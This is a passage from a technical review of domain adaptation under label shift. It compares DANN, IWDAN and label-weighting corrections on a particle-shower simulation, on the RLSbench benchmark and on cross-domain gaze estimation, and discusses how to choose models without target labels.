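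| Fading and distribution of energies | 0.143 | 0.14 |

DANN works well when the energies have the same distribution in both domains. When only the energy distribution changes, the network needs no correction because it can predict the energy almost exactly from the signals. Using DANN in this case makes the predictions worse, and with a stronger alignment loss the training collapses. When both the fading and the energy distribution change, even DANN's best setting does about as badly as no adaptation.

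Kharuk weighted the simulated showers so that their predicted energies had the same distribution as the target's, and updated the weights after every pass through the data. This extends the idea behind IWDAN from class labels to numerical ones. The method limited the error across a range of energy shifts where DANN did not. DANN did better only when the two energy distributions were nearly the same, because fluctuations in the estimated weights made Kharuk's method less accurate there.

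The second row of the table also suggests that transfer can be accurate without GLS. After successful adaptation with DANN, a simple classifier could use the network's features to tell the two domains apart with 94% accuracy, up from 83% without adaptation. The energies had the same distribution in both domains, so features that satisfied GLS would have had the same distribution too. The feature distributions clearly differed, yet the predictions were nearly right. The network had apparently learned to use the rate of fading to infer the energy, so its features had to retain the difference in fading between the domains.

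Kharuk proposes a way to check whether to align at all, without using target labels. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct source examples, and the analyst divides its reconstruction error on the target by its error on fresh source examples. The ratio was 1.0 when only the energies changed and about 20 when the pulse shape or the fading changed. Real data would probably give less clear-cut ratios.

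### Choosing a model without target labels

The accuracies in the 2020 study are the best that each network reached on the test data at any point in training. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. This choice may well make IWDAN's gains look smaller than they would at the end of training. But finding the best point to stop requires target labels, so an analyst without them should expect lower accuracy.

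In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on held-out source data, then repeated the analysis using target accuracy. The results differed by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data. Luo and Ren's class weights improved conditional alignment by at most 2 points, so comparisons between methods can depend on how each study picks its models.

The discriminator's loss does not help in choosing the strength of alignment. In Kharuk's simulation, it settled at the value for random guessing whether the adaptation had succeeded or failed. Kharuk instead trains several networks that differ only in their random starting points, and picks the strength at which their predictions agree best. In every case tested, the result was within 25% of the best result that could have been obtained by using target labels to choose the strength. But networks can also agree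 on a wrong answer, and the rule has not yet been shown to work outside this simulation.

### Simulated and natural label shift

Deleting random examples from a class changes how common the class is without changing what its members look like, which makes it easy to measure the effect of label proportions alone. When proportions change naturally, the members of a class can change too. Garg and colleagues point out that as COVID-19 became more or less common, treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself also changed, so the sick patients of one month were not a random sample of those from another.

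Simulated shifts may make the weights look easier to estimate than they are. In *RLSbench*, the quality of the estimated proportions depended on how the inputs within each class had changed. The 2026 paper *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* similarly argues that methods which give low weights to classes missing from the target generally rely on the difference between the domains being negligible. It, too, tests its method on benchmark image collections.

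On the complete collections, where nobody created the label shift on purpose, IWDAN improved on DANN by 1.2 to 2.7 points, and IWCDAN improved on CDAN by at most 1.1 points. These collections are unusually well balanced, however, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform in a hospital where a disease has become five times rarer.

A more informative case is estimating where people are looking from pictures of their faces. Yang, Chen and Ren (2025), in *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation*, trained on two datasets with a wide range of gaze directions and tested on two with a narrower range. The label shift comes from how researchers collected the data. The table gives the average error in degrees on two of the four tasks:

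| Correction | ETH-XGaze to EyeDiap | Gaze360 to MPIIFaceGaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.03 | 7.41 |
| Label weights only | 6.70 | 6.37 |
| Conditional alignment only | 7.15 | 6.44 |
| Both | 6.21 | 5.43 |

Weighting the labels reduces error more than conditional alignment does on both tasks. Adding the weights to conditional alignment removes another 13% and 16% of the error, compared with only about 3% in Luo and Ren's Office-Home test. The difference may arise because inputs with different labels look more alike in these tasks than in Office-Home. A blurred picture of a face could fit a range of gaze directions, so it helps to know which directions are common, but most pictures of a bicycle can be identified without knowing how common bicycles are.

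The weights in this study are approximate. Yang and colleagues fit a bell-shaped distribution to the network's own predictions on the target, and multiply the loss for each source example by that distribution's density. The class-weight formula also divides by the source density. Omitting this division makes no difference if the source directions are evenly spread, but otherwise it overweights directions common in the source. Their alignment loss also includes a marginal alignment term, which conflicts with GLS when the label distributions differ. The lower error therefore supports combining the two kinds of correction more than the exact theory.

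Methods that ignore label shift can also come close to the GLS method's accuracy. With the same small network, ResNet-18, the best of them had an average error of 6.20 degrees over the four tasks, compared with 6.06 for the GLS method, and at least one of them did better than the GLS method on two of the tasks. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the GLS correction reduced the average error from 8.99 to 7.27 degrees, but on one task it reduced the error by only 5%.

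Most of these results come from networks that are small by 2026 standards, such as ResNets and DistilBERT, a compact language model. A model pretrained on far more varied data may already give clip art and photographs similar features, in which case alignment would help less. Its predictions could still reflect the wrong mix of classes, so the label correction might matter more relative to alignment. Iqbal and colleagues' 2026 tests of recent commercial models, described earlier, only adjusted probabilities, so they don't show whether learning a new representation would still help.
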